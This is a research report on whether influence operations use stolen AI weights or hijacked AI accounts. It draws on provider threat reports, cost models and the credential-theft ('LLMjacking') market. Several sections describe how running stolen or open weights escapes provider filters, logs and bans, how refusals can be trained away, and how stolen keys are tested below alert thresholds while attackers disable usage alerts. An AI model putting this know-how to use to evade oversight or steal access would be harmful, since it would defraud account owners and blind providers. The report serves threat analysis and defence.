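# Stolen AI models and hijacked AI accounts as tools for influence operations

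## Influence operations, hosted AI models and the ways to get at them

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does, often on behalf of a state. Its operators need a steady supply of writing, such as social media posts, comments, news articles and biographies of invented people. AI language models can now produce most of this. But most of the strongest models are hosted, which means they run on a company's computers and customers use them over the internet. These companies, called providers, ban influence operators when they find them.

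An operator who has lost an account, works from a country the provider does not serve, or fears identification may therefore consider theft. The operator could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which together with the code are enough to run the model. Or the operator could steal a customer's credential, such as a password or an API key, and use the hosted model in the customer's name and at the customer's expense. Security researchers have documented credential theft well, mostly as a trade in resold access called LLMjacking, but they have not documented its use for influence operations.

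The idea that propagandists might steal a language model goes back to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, a joint study by OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper, which grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, describes its task as "inherently speculative". Providers have since repeatedly documented AI use in influence operations. OpenAI had been publishing such cases for two and a half years when it released *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

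### The work that operators give to AI

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation without regard to whether its message is true, so an accurate article under an invented byline can qualify. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a more recent definition that emphasizes hiding who the actors are or what they intend. An operation may aim to persuade people, to stir up those who already agree, or only to distract from an unwelcome story by filling the conversation with other material. Distraction depends more on volume than on quality, so an operator who wants only to distract has little use for the best model on the market.

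Before language models, the writing often exposed influence operations. Networks of automated accounts posted identical text, and platforms learned to look for it. Inside Syria Media Center, a front site of Russian military intelligence, published articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. The people writing under these names began to plagiarise one another, and an editor who had received one of the submissions asked about the plagiarism, got an odd reply and started to investigate. A language model writes new text each time, in seconds, so operators no longer need to repeat or plagiarise text.

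OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a set of case studies from February, illustrates the range of tasks. One network, with users in countries including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, worked on behalf of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. It generated short news items for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine outlets, translated articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, and wrote readers' comments, mostly under articles it had supplied itself. Another user, probably in Russia, produced commentary on African politics, much of which appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found no trace of him in Norway's research register or the university's library. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*,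 the Iranian operation that the company exposed in October used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with roughly a dozen outlets. Accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also asked for code to automate logins across several social media platforms.

Influence operations also use hosted models for administrative work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) recounts how Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. A Russian group used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing at a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center. Johnson writes that OpenAI concluded from these reports that the group probably controlled the centre, whose local employees seem not to have known who they were working for. Such documents are very useful to investigators,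 but only if they pass through a provider's computers.

All of these cases show operators using AI. None of them is evidence that anyone stole it.

Goldstein and colleagues also give a simple calculation of when a model saves money. Let *w* be a writer's hourly wage, *L<sub>h</sub>* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L<sub>r</sub>* the number of machine drafts a person can review in an hour, *p* the share of drafts that are usable, and *c* the cost of generating one draft. Writing *n* posts by hand costs *nw/L<sub>h</sub>*. With a model the operator needs *n/p* drafts, each of which costs *c* to generate and *w/L<sub>r</sub>* to review, so the total is (*n/p*)(*c + w/L<sub>r</sub>*). If *c* is close to nothing, the model is cheaper whenever

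*L<sub>r</sub>/L<sub>h</sub>* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, a person has to be able to read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is not difficult. The formula also shows that theft saves little money, because stolen access lowers *c*, which is already tiny for anyone who runs a freely available model. The benefit of theft would have to come mainly from better drafts, which raise *p*.

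### From login to output

When a person signs in to a hosted model with a password, the service returns a session token, a string that the browser sends with every later message so the person does not have to log in again. Instead of logging in, a program sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. In both cases, the provider looks up the account, checks that it is in good standing and within its limits, and charges the use to it. The provider cannot see who is typing, so for most purposes it treats anyone with a valid token or key as the customer.

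The request may then pass through a filter that looks for forbidden topics. DALL·E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, used one to try to screen out requests for "violent, adult, or political" pictures. If a text request gets through, software splits it into short pieces called tokens. The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Another filter may check the answer before the customer receives it, and the provider can log the whole exchange. The customer can send queries and receive outputs but cannot download the model's weights.

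Safeguards therefore sit in two places, the model's weights and the provider's service. Training makes the model likely to decline certain requests, and any copy of the weights keeps that tendency, though anyone who holds a copy can train it away. Filters, logs, usage limits and account bans are part of the provider's service, so none of them apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

A Chinese case in OpenAI's February report shows the difference. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. So the refusal did little more than withhold ChatGPT's help with the planning. But OpenAI learned from the user's conversations about an effort with at least hundreds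 of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it banned the user's account.

Much of what a provider can do depends on knowing who its customers are. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a provider could ask applicants to state their purpose and cut them off if their use drifts from it, admit only trusted institutions, or review accounts with unusually heavy traffic. It could also store outputs so that a platform that finds a suspicious post can ask which account generated it. Hijacking undermines these measures because a thief with a respectable firm's key is trusted as if they were the firm, and a search of stored outputs leads investigators to the firm instead of the thief.

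### Four stages, and where theft fits

The 2023 study divides an AI-assisted operation into four stages, as security analysts divide an attack into a "kill chain" to find where they can interrupt it.

1. *Model design and construction.* Somebody has built a model that writes realistic text. Developers could make its outputs easier to detect, or governments could control the supply of AI chips.
2. *Model access.* The operator can reach such a model regularly and reliably. Providers could restrict use, agree on norms for releasing models, or close security holes.
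3. *Content dissemination.* The operator has accounts, websites or willing outlets through which to spread the text. Platforms could demand proof that a human being is posting, or work with AI providers to identify generated content.
4. *Belief formation.* The text reaches people whom it can influence. Media literacy campaigns aim at this stage.

Theft belongs to the second stage. An operator can use a model directly, build one or steal one, and a countermeasure at this stage should obstruct at least one of these options. But access to a model, however the operator got it, does not help with the later stages, because a model does not come with followers. A user with links to the Russian "Rybar" network generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while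 the one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

Changes in belief are harder to observe. OpenAI rated the Russian operation of October 2026 at 5 and the Iranian one at 4 on a six-point impact scale, on which Johnson notes that few campaigns rise above 1 or 2. The ratings are based on signs that a story has spread, such as fact-checks and official denials, and do not establish whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 study, still treats that as an open question.

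### What the 2023 study proposed against theft

In section 5.3.3 of the study, on AI providers closing their security vulnerabilities, Goldstein and colleagues write that formal access rules may not constrain a determined propagandist. Spies may steal a model, or information that helps their employer to build one. Insiders at an AI company may provide access. Attackers may also tamper with a model without stealing it, for instance by poisoning it or compromising a supplier, so that it produces their propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues add elsewhere that the more companies and governments invest in powerful models, the more likely a propagandist is to get hold of one, "legitimately or via theft". The propagandist could then fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) for a particular language or subject.

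Section 5.3.3 covers the developer's own premises and staff, not hijacked customer accounts. Its main remedy is a red team, a group the developer employs to act as an attacker. It recommends that red teams look for insider threats and mathematically sophisticated attacks on the training process, as well as ordinary software flaws. According to the section, these teams probably won't find everything, and probably no technical fix will be enough for weaknesses that seem inherent in modern AI systems.

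They assess this measure, like all the others, under four headings:

- *Technical feasibility*: developers can run some red-team exercises already, but some methods of protecting valuable digital assets remain research problems.
- *Social feasibility*: each developer can act alone. Stricter usage rules, by comparison, require providers to move together, since customers can leave for a laxer competitor.
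- *Downside risk*: none that is obvious.
- *Impact*: the measure helps only insofar as future protected models are better for propaganda than models already in public hands.

The last of these matters most. If a freely available model writes propaganda as well as a guarded one, even perfect security for the guarded model makes no difference. According to the study's summary table, the measure "only affects one route to model access". In September 2022 the largest public model was two to three times smaller than the largest private ones, so a thief would have gained something by stealing a private model, at least by the crude measure of size. Even so, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a short companion to the study, predicted that propagandists would turn to open-source models if developers kept the best models private or behind an interface.

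The same condition applies to hijacked accounts, except that access to a hosted model can be worth stealing even when a public model writes equally well, because using a hosted model requires no hardware and little skill.

### Six routes to a model

Some ways of getting at a model fall between honest registration and outright theft of its weights. A relay is a server that passes many customers' requests to a hosted model under pooled credentials, which may be stolen, and so hides who sent them. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities, without access to the original weights. In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues considered theft through repeated queries expensive and not yet demonstrated against the interface of a large general-purpose model. By September 2026 Anthropic was accusing Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's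 capabilities, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The accusation was not about influence operators. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it without stealing anything.

| Route | What the operator gains | Safeguards that remain | Who can still see the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | A strong model at once, with no hardware | All: refusals, filters, logs, bans | The provider, with the operator's sign-up and payment details (possibly false) |
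| Hijacked account | The same, under the victim's name and on the victim's bill | Refusals, filters and logs; a ban falls on the victim's account | The provider; the victim, through bills and usage records |
| Relay | A hosted model without an account there | Refusals and filters; logs and bans attach to the pooled credentials | The relay's owner, who can read the requests; the provider, which sees many customers mixed together |
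| Stolen weights | A private copy of a proprietary model, open to retraining | Refusals only, and the operator can train them away | Nobody at the provider, unless it notices the theft itself |
| Copied model | Some of the original's abilities in a model under the operator's control | The provider's safeguards during copying; afterwards only such refusals as carried over | The provider during copying, nobody there afterwards |
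| Open-weight model | A free and lawful copy, open to retraining | Refusals only, and the operator can train them away | Nobody at the developer; a hosting company if the operator rents computers |

The routes differ mainly in whether the model runs on the provider's computers. When an operator sends requests to a hosted model, the provider has records and can cut off access, even if it is mistaken about who the operator is. When the operator runs the weights itself, the provider has no records of that use and can't cut it off. Stolen weights offer no more privacy than an open-weight model in this respect. They may offer a better model, but the operator must find suitable machines and people able to run them.

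Social media platforms can still see what an influence operation posts, however it gets access to an AI model, because the text has to appear somewhere. OpenAI began investigating the user behind the Godsin articles after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that had carried that user's posts.

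## Would an influence operator need to steal access?

The influence operators that AI companies have exposed so far seem to have managed without stealing access. They reached hosted models through a VPN (a service that makes traffic appear to come from another country), paid for subscriptions, or ran open-weight models on their own machines. The threat from theft therefore depends on what it would give an operator that these easier methods don't.

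### How the exposed operators got access

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The accounts very likely originated in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its models. The operators used VPNs to reach the models and have not been shown to have stolen access. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English comments, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. They also had it draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The institute's website, the centre of the campaign, did not get its articles from OpenAI's models. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 had been taken from elsewhere on the internet, and one piece on migration was falsely credited to an Australian professor of food science.

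OpenAI named the two operations it exposed in October "Dark Clark" (Russian) and "Bogus Bylines" (Iranian). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Dark Clark operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them generate campaign material. They did generate some, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT more heavily, using it to polish long articles, draft pitches to editors, and write batches of comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk reports that both groups used VPNs.

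| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Reported access | Impact rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Social media posts, replies, logos | VPN | Low end of 3 |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, some forged documents and audio scripts | VPN | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | VPN | 4 for the articles, 2 for the comments |

The ratings use the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign that anyone else picked it up, and Category 3 means activity on several platforms with some signs of a real audience. Dark Clark is the first Category 5 operation OpenAI has disrupted. None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence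 Ops* (2024).

The cases suggest that better AI does not explain the higher scores. Dark Clark got the highest rating even though its operators seldom used ChatGPT for campaign content. The Iranian operators used the same service for their articles and comments, but the articles scored two categories higher because editors published them. OpenAI has also found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake social media accounts.

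One of Dark Clark's successes needed very little technology. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima, Peru, from an address that purported to belong to the regional education directorate, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the nationalist Stepan Bandera. The group's reports are weak evidence of impact because it sometimes claimed successes that were not its own, but OpenAI did find matching stories published afterwards in the Peruvian and Polish press. A stronger model would probably have added little to this scheme, which depended on a fake email address and a grasp of Polish–Ukrainian history.

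### Paying for a model, or running one

Some operators have apparently paid for access instead of stealing it. Politology is a Russian network that grew out of the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a mercenary company, and leaked documents show that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service took control of it. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) reports that investigators found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated the network's activities in the Central African Republic. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports that opposition politicians there called for an inquiry after Anthropic revealed that a Russian agent had used Claude to produce material discrediting them.

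In February 2026 a group of media outlets began publishing stories based on 74 of Politology's internal documents. Investigations with Impact's *Breached* (2026) describes the network's response, using a second leak that includes security memos from March and May. In the memos, Politology treats AI tools as a possible source of leaks. Staff must remove names and other sensitive details from anything they type into a language model and delete temporary sessions straight after use. Politology also decided to run AI models on its own hardware instead of in the cloud, though it acknowledged risks such as malware, configuration errors and physical access to the equipment.

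These memos are unusually direct evidence of how a frightened operator thinks about access. They record a decision but do not show that the machines are running or that staff follow the rules. Dark Clark's operators took credit for several actions that investigators had already linked to Politology, but OpenAI could not determine whether the two were the same organisation. If they were, staff were still giving ChatGPT internal reports about events in May 2026, after the first memo.

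Other operators already run their own models. In 2025 Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers. Meta had released Llama 3 as an open-weight model the year before. These models were some way behind the best, but using them meant that CopyCop had no provider that could refuse its requests, read them or ban it.

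### What the text costs

An operator producing 10,000 social media posts a day, at 150 tokens each, would need 1.5 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $22.50 a day, or about $8,200 a year. At the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023, it would cost $90 a day. Paying people to write the posts at 44 cents each, a 2023 estimate for Russian operations, would cost $4,400 a day.

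An operator who steals access saves at most the $22.50. Somebody still has to read the drafts, run the social media accounts and find an audience.

The 44-cent estimate comes from Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, which extends the simple calculation by Goldstein and colleagues. Musser keeps the wage *w*, the generation cost *c* and the usable share *p* from that calculation, writes *L* for the posts a person writes in an hour, and adds *α*, the number of times faster a person can review a draft than write a post. The model then saves money when

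(*w*/(*αL*) + *c*)/*p* < *w*/*L*.

Nobody outside these operations knows the true values, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges:

- *w*: $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda employers.
- *L*: 5 to 25 posts an hour, from the same kinds of sources. One employer expected 200 comments a shift.
- *α*: 2 to 10, from studies of programmers working with AI assistants.
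- *c*: $0.0006 to $0.024 per draft, based on 2023 prices and posts of about 40 tokens.

On average, a language model breaks even when about 25% of its drafts are usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). A model with 75% usable drafts would save about $3 million over ten million posts (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). Most of the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from *α*. None of Musser's main estimates depends heavily on *c*, the only cost in the formula that stolen access removes.

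### What monitoring costs an operator

A provider that watches for misuse adds another cost. Let *d* be the chance that any one output leads to a ban, and *P* the cost of getting back in. Musser assumed that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, and called that assumption perhaps generous.

If the operator's only alternative is to write by hand, monitoring can be a strong deterrent. Monitoring has little effect if it leads to fewer than about one ban per thousand outputs. If 75% of a model's drafts are usable, the operator would abandon the model at a detection rate of about 4% per output (interval 0.9% to 12%).

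A freely available model changes this, because the operator can switch to it. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the usable share of the hosted model's drafts and *p*<sub>2</sub> that of the public model's. If generating a draft costs the same on both, the hosted model remains the cheaper choice only while

*dP* < (*w*/(*αL*) + *c*)(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*p*<sub>2</sub>.

The left side is the expected cost of bans per draft, and the right side is the cost of handling one draft multiplied by the hosted model's percentage advantage. When that advantage is small, even light monitoring is enough to make the operator switch to the public model, and tighter monitoring after that adds no further cost. If the public model is 90% as reliable as the hosted one, the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. Elsewhere in the paper, Musser gives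 $740,000 for models with usable shares of 75% and 70%, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million. The second figure seems inconsistent with the first, because those two models are closer in reliability and monitoring should therefore cost the operator less. The direction of the result is safer to rely on than either dollar figure.

A hijacked account is a way to reduce *dP*. It may lower *d* if the victim's normal traffic hides the operator's, or *P* if the operator has another stolen key ready. But on cost alone, the benefit cannot exceed what the operator would lose by switching to an open-weight model.

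Stealing a model's weights is a fixed cost, like training or fine-tuning a model. Compared with writing by hand, a theft that cost $1 million would pay for itself after about 2.3 million posts. But an operator can also start from a free model. Musser compared a public model, fine-tuned for $600 until 85% of its drafts were usable, with a perfectly reliable model that cost $4.6 million to train. The expensive model was worthwhile only beyond about 410 million posts, with an interval from 82 million to 1.1 billion. The threshold would be the same for a perfectly reliable model stolen at a cost of $4.6 million.

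Few propagandists write that much. In the data on state-linked operations that Twitter released for October 2018 to December 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey appear to have passed ten million tweets. By one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million comments a year, but many scattered officials write them, and none of these officials would gain much from paying for a model. Propaganda alone is therefore a poor reason to steal weights. A state that had already stolen them for hacking or industrial espionage could still give them to its propagandists at little extra cost. The cost model does not cover this possibility.

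These dollar figures are out of date. They are based on Russian wages from 2014 to 2022 and the prices of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and they cover only tweets. The inequalities do not depend on those numbers, so anyone with current figures can substitute them.

### What a better model is worth

In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. That lag is in general ability, including hard programming and mathematics, and most propaganda tasks are much easier. The gap that matters to an operator is in the share of drafts that are usable, and there seems to be no public measurement of that for current models.

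The cost model can still give a sense of scale. The example is again 10,000 posts a day, and reviewing a draft costs about six cents at the midpoints of Musser's ranges for wages and working speed. The comparison assumes that generating a draft costs the same on either AI model.

| Usable drafts | Drafts needed | Review | Tokens at $15 per million | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13,333 | $810 | $30 | $840 |
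| 85% | 11,765 | $715 | $26 | $742 |

If the open-weight model's rate is 75% and the hosted model's is 85%, using the hosted model saves about $99 a day, and stealing access to it saves another $26. If the rates were 95% and 98%, using the hosted model would save only about $20. As both kinds of model get better at simple writing, this part of the motive shrinks, even if the gap on harder work stays wide.

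Quality could matter in ways that a count of usable drafts does not capture. Musser points out that clumsy translations have often exposed operators, and that a language model rarely makes such mistakes. But the Burke operators had ChatGPT and still left an article on their website about Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of the Slavic word for "traffic light". The profile of a Telegram channel whose logo they made read "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operators were not getting the full benefit of the model they already had, so a better one probably would not have helped much.

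That carelessness also limits what a cost model can predict. Musser asks whether propagandists look for the best option or settle for a good enough one, and suspects they may prefer tools that are easy to adopt even when others are cheaper. An operator with that preference might well choose a stolen key over an open-weight model that somebody has to set up.

### Images, video and agents

Generating an image or video clip costs more than generating a short post, so stolen access could save more money. Musser's formula still applies if the cost of review includes any touch-ups by a designer. Suppose, for illustration, that a short clip costs $2 to generate and one in four is usable. An operator who wants 50 usable clips a day would then pay $400 a day for 200 attempts, far more than the text in the earlier example costs. Checking all 200 clips for two minutes each at the same wage would cost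 about $36, so generation would become the larger expense.

The operations on record have needed nowhere near that number. OpenAI described one that ran YouTube and TikTok channels with an AI newsreader. The TikTok channel posted 56 videos, which would have cost about $450 at the same invented price. The most viewed video got 63,300 views and the least viewed 87, and OpenAI found no evidence that the videos spread further. Operators can also divide the work among several services. A likely Russian operation that came back after an earlier disruption used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

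Agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, could raise the cost more than video does. An agent that runs a fake persona has to read other people's posts, remember what the persona has said, and decide when to reply. If this took 20,000 tokens for every post published, 10,000 posts a day would use 200 million tokens. At a flat $15 per million tokens, that is $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year, and saving money would then be a serious motive for stealing access.

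An operator can get much of the same effect for less money. Ordinary code can do the repetitive work, and the accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The operator pays once for the tokens used to write the program, and can leave the remaining writing to a small open-weight model. The financial motive for stealing access is strongest for an operator who wants thousands of personas that hold convincing conversations and who cannot get adequate results from its own model. None of the operations described here worked that way.

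### Motives other than money

The likely Russian operation returned after it was banned, so a ban does not necessarily end a campaign. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, each ban costs the operator about $7 in wages, so a stolen key has little advantage over opening a new account. Strict identity checks at registration would make hijacked accounts more attractive, because a legitimate customer's account has already passed them.

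VPNs were enough to get operators past regional blocks in the August and October cases, but did not hide them for long, since OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia and Iran. A stolen account would be more useful if a provider began to require local identity documents or payment cards.

*Avoiding attribution* is the best reason to use someone else's account, because the provider's records point to the victim. But much of what gave these operators away was in the conversations. Dark Clark's operators wrote in Russian, described their work to a superior and repeatedly asked about Politology and Wagner. They would have left the same clues in a hijacked account. An operator who fears that a provider will read the prompts needs a model that no provider runs. Politology reached that conclusion in its memos, which did not suggest stealing one.

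Providers limit access to some of their most capable models, and an operator might steal an approved customer's credentials to use one. So far there is little sign of demand for this. Anthropic's account of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 includes a section on influence operations, but the only case involving its Fable or Mythos classes of model was one of illicit distillation. The other actors used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attempts are.

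*Escaping safeguards.* Stealing a credential doesn't remove the hosted model's refusals. An operator who wants a model without them can use an open-weight one, as CopyCop did with its uncensored versions of Llama. Many of the tasks in these cases, such as translating an article, tidying a status report or designing a logo, also look harmless on their own, so a model has little reason to refuse them.

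Of these motives, the strongest for hijacking an account are avoiding attribution and getting past stricter identity checks. Stealing weights makes the most sense for an operator who needs both privacy and a capability that no open-weight model has. Nothing in the public record shows an influence operation with both needs.

### Why a confirmed case would be hard to find

There appears to be no publicly confirmed influence operation that ran on stolen AI credentials or stolen weights. Storm-2139, the best-known group to face a lawsuit over stolen AI access, ran a resale business. The closest example in OpenAI's influence cases involves an operation's X account, Focus Lens News, which had 17,000 followers. Someone created the account in November 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then left it silent until mid-2024, a history that OpenAI considers typical of compromised and repurposed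 accounts. Unlike a stolen AI account, an old social media account brings followers and an appearance of age, which an operator cannot easily create.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it looks, because public reports often omit the details needed to identify one. OpenAI's account of the Burke operation mentions the VPNs but does not explain how the operators registered or paid for their ChatGPT accounts, so readers cannot tell whether some of those accounts belonged to other people. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report does not give overall figures for the misuse the company detects. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how many cases it left unpublished.

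Generating text also adds little to a bill. A company that spends thousands of dollars a month on a hosted model may not notice another $22 a day, but a thief who resells access to hundreds of customers runs up a bill that somebody will question. Investigators are therefore more likely to discover large commercial thefts than a propagandist's modest use. A victim who does notice would naturally cancel the key and dispute the charges. Nobody would learn that the thief was writing political comments unless someone had kept the prompts and read them.

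Even then, two groups of investigators would have to combine their evidence to confirm the case. The provider or its customer can show that someone stole the credential, while a social media platform or an outside researcher can show that a set of posts belongs to an influence operation. Somebody then has to match the posts to outputs from the stolen account. A relay makes this harder, and an operator who buys access through one may not know that the access was stolen.

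An operator using stolen weights would leave no provider logs to match. Investigators would have to recognise the model from its published text, seize the computer that ran it, or obtain internal documents like those that leaked from Politology.

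## How credentials for AI services are stolen and resold

An influence operator can buy access to somebody else's AI account instead of stealing it. Since 2024, thieves and resellers have built a market in such access, which security companies have described in some detail. The customers these companies mention include developers looking for a discount, people banned by their provider, and other criminals, but not influence operators. The evidence therefore covers theft and resale, and any conclusions about propaganda are inferences.

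Usually, someone finds or steals a credential, a script checks which AI models it gives access to, and a reseller adds it to a pool and sells access to the pool. One group may do all of this, but *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has begun to see separate groups carry out the break-ins and the resale.

### What different credentials give a thief

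A stolen API key often gives the thief only the use of a model, but that can still be expensive for the owner. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many providers don't limit how much an account can use and send the bill at the end of a cycle. The owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

A cloud identity is a login or key for an account at a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rents out AI models alongside storage and computing power. A thief who steals one with enough permissions can switch on AI services and create new keys, so even a company that uses no AI can be billed for the thief's use. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases Google investigated, the victim had never activated the services the thief used. Unit 42 found that thieves also use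 privileged developer accounts to add models, remove billing limits, and turn off usage alerts and logs.

A consumer chatbot login, which may be a password or a session token, gives access to the owner's past conversations and to a chat window with the features and usage limits of the owner's subscription.

| Credential | What it opens | What limits the thief | Possible use for an influence operator |
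|---|---|---|---|
| API key | One provider's models, from any program | Spending and rate limits, if the owner has set them | Text in bulk |
| Cloud identity | Whatever its permissions allow, often including several developers' models and the victim's other data | Permissions and quotas | Text in bulk, and replacement keys after a revocation |
| Consumer chatbot login | A chat window and the owner's conversation history | The plan's usage limits; the owner may notice unfamiliar chats | Small amounts of text and images, made by hand |

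The evidence is strongest for API keys and cloud identities, and thinnest for chatbot logins. The closest documented case to chatbot login theft involves a group that Google tracks as UNC6993. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the group set up a fake page for joining a community of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service and got them to copy back data that contained their session token. With the token, the group could access an account without a password or a second login factor.

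Unit 42 also reproduces a Chinese-language advertisement that offers Gemini 3.1 Pro, with video generation and other features of a consumer plan, for ¥32.9 (about $5). The accounts may not be stolen, since a reseller could instead have registered them in bulk.

This gap in the evidence matters because much of the work in the exposed influence operations, such as polishing an article or drafting a pitch to an editor, requires only a chat window. The thefts that investigators know most about involve credentials that give more access than such an operator would need.

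### Where the credentials come from

Developers often write a key into a program so that it can call a model, then publish the code with the key still in it. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that 88% of the leaked Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials that researchers tested still worked. Each of the 768 keys in the title gave full control of an account, and 526 were root keys, the most powerful kind. AWS sells access to models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock, so a key like this may give a thief access to Claude as well as the victim's files.

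Some owners may not realise that their key gives access to an AI model. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that thousands of Google Cloud keys in public web pages and code could be used to access Gemini if the owner's project had AI services switched on. It was not known at the time whether thieves had exploited this. One Reddit user claimed that use of a stolen key had led to $82,314 in charges in two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month.

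Malware on developers' computers is another source of stolen credentials. JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (2026) traces one theft to an employee who asked Google's AI how to update Claude's command-line tools and ended up with malware that stole API keys. On 7 May, only 3 of 93 antivirus vendors flagged the malware as suspicious. In June, researchers found at least 15 malicious plugins for JetBrains programming software, according to The Hacker News' *LLMjacking*. All of them posed as AI coding assistants, which have a legitimate reason to ask for an AI key.

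Credential theft can spread from software suppliers to their customers. Attackers have put malicious packages in npm, a public library of code that programmers reuse. The packages steal credentials from each developer's machine and copy themselves into whatever that developer releases next. Unit 42 thinks that two of these campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, stole enough credentials to supply resellers for years.

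In Google's cases, thieves most often got in with an exposed or stolen cloud credential. They then searched the victim's code, databases and access logs for more credentials, according to The Hacker News. AI agents can speed up this search. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google suspects the attacker wanted money.

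### Testing what a key opens

Resellers have little use for a stolen cloud key unless it gives access to a model that customers want, so thieves test keys before selling them. The tests are usually too small to show up on a bill. Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* summarises a 2024 case in which a script checked whether keys worked and what they permitted, without running any real queries. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group in Google's investigations collected keys from public code and tested them with tiny requests that stayed below the victims' alert thresholds.

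*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this stage. It describes a small network of honeypots, computers set up to look like careless targets, with files containing decoy AWS credentials that raise an alert when anyone uses them. Over six days from late August, a thief using six rented Google Cloud machines took 53 decoys. The thief used a program disguised as AI companies' web crawlers to look for the files in which developers keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief's program tried the AWS credentials on the cheapest text model in Bedrock. The experiment followed only one thief, but it recorded the theft and the test directly, which most reports cannot do.

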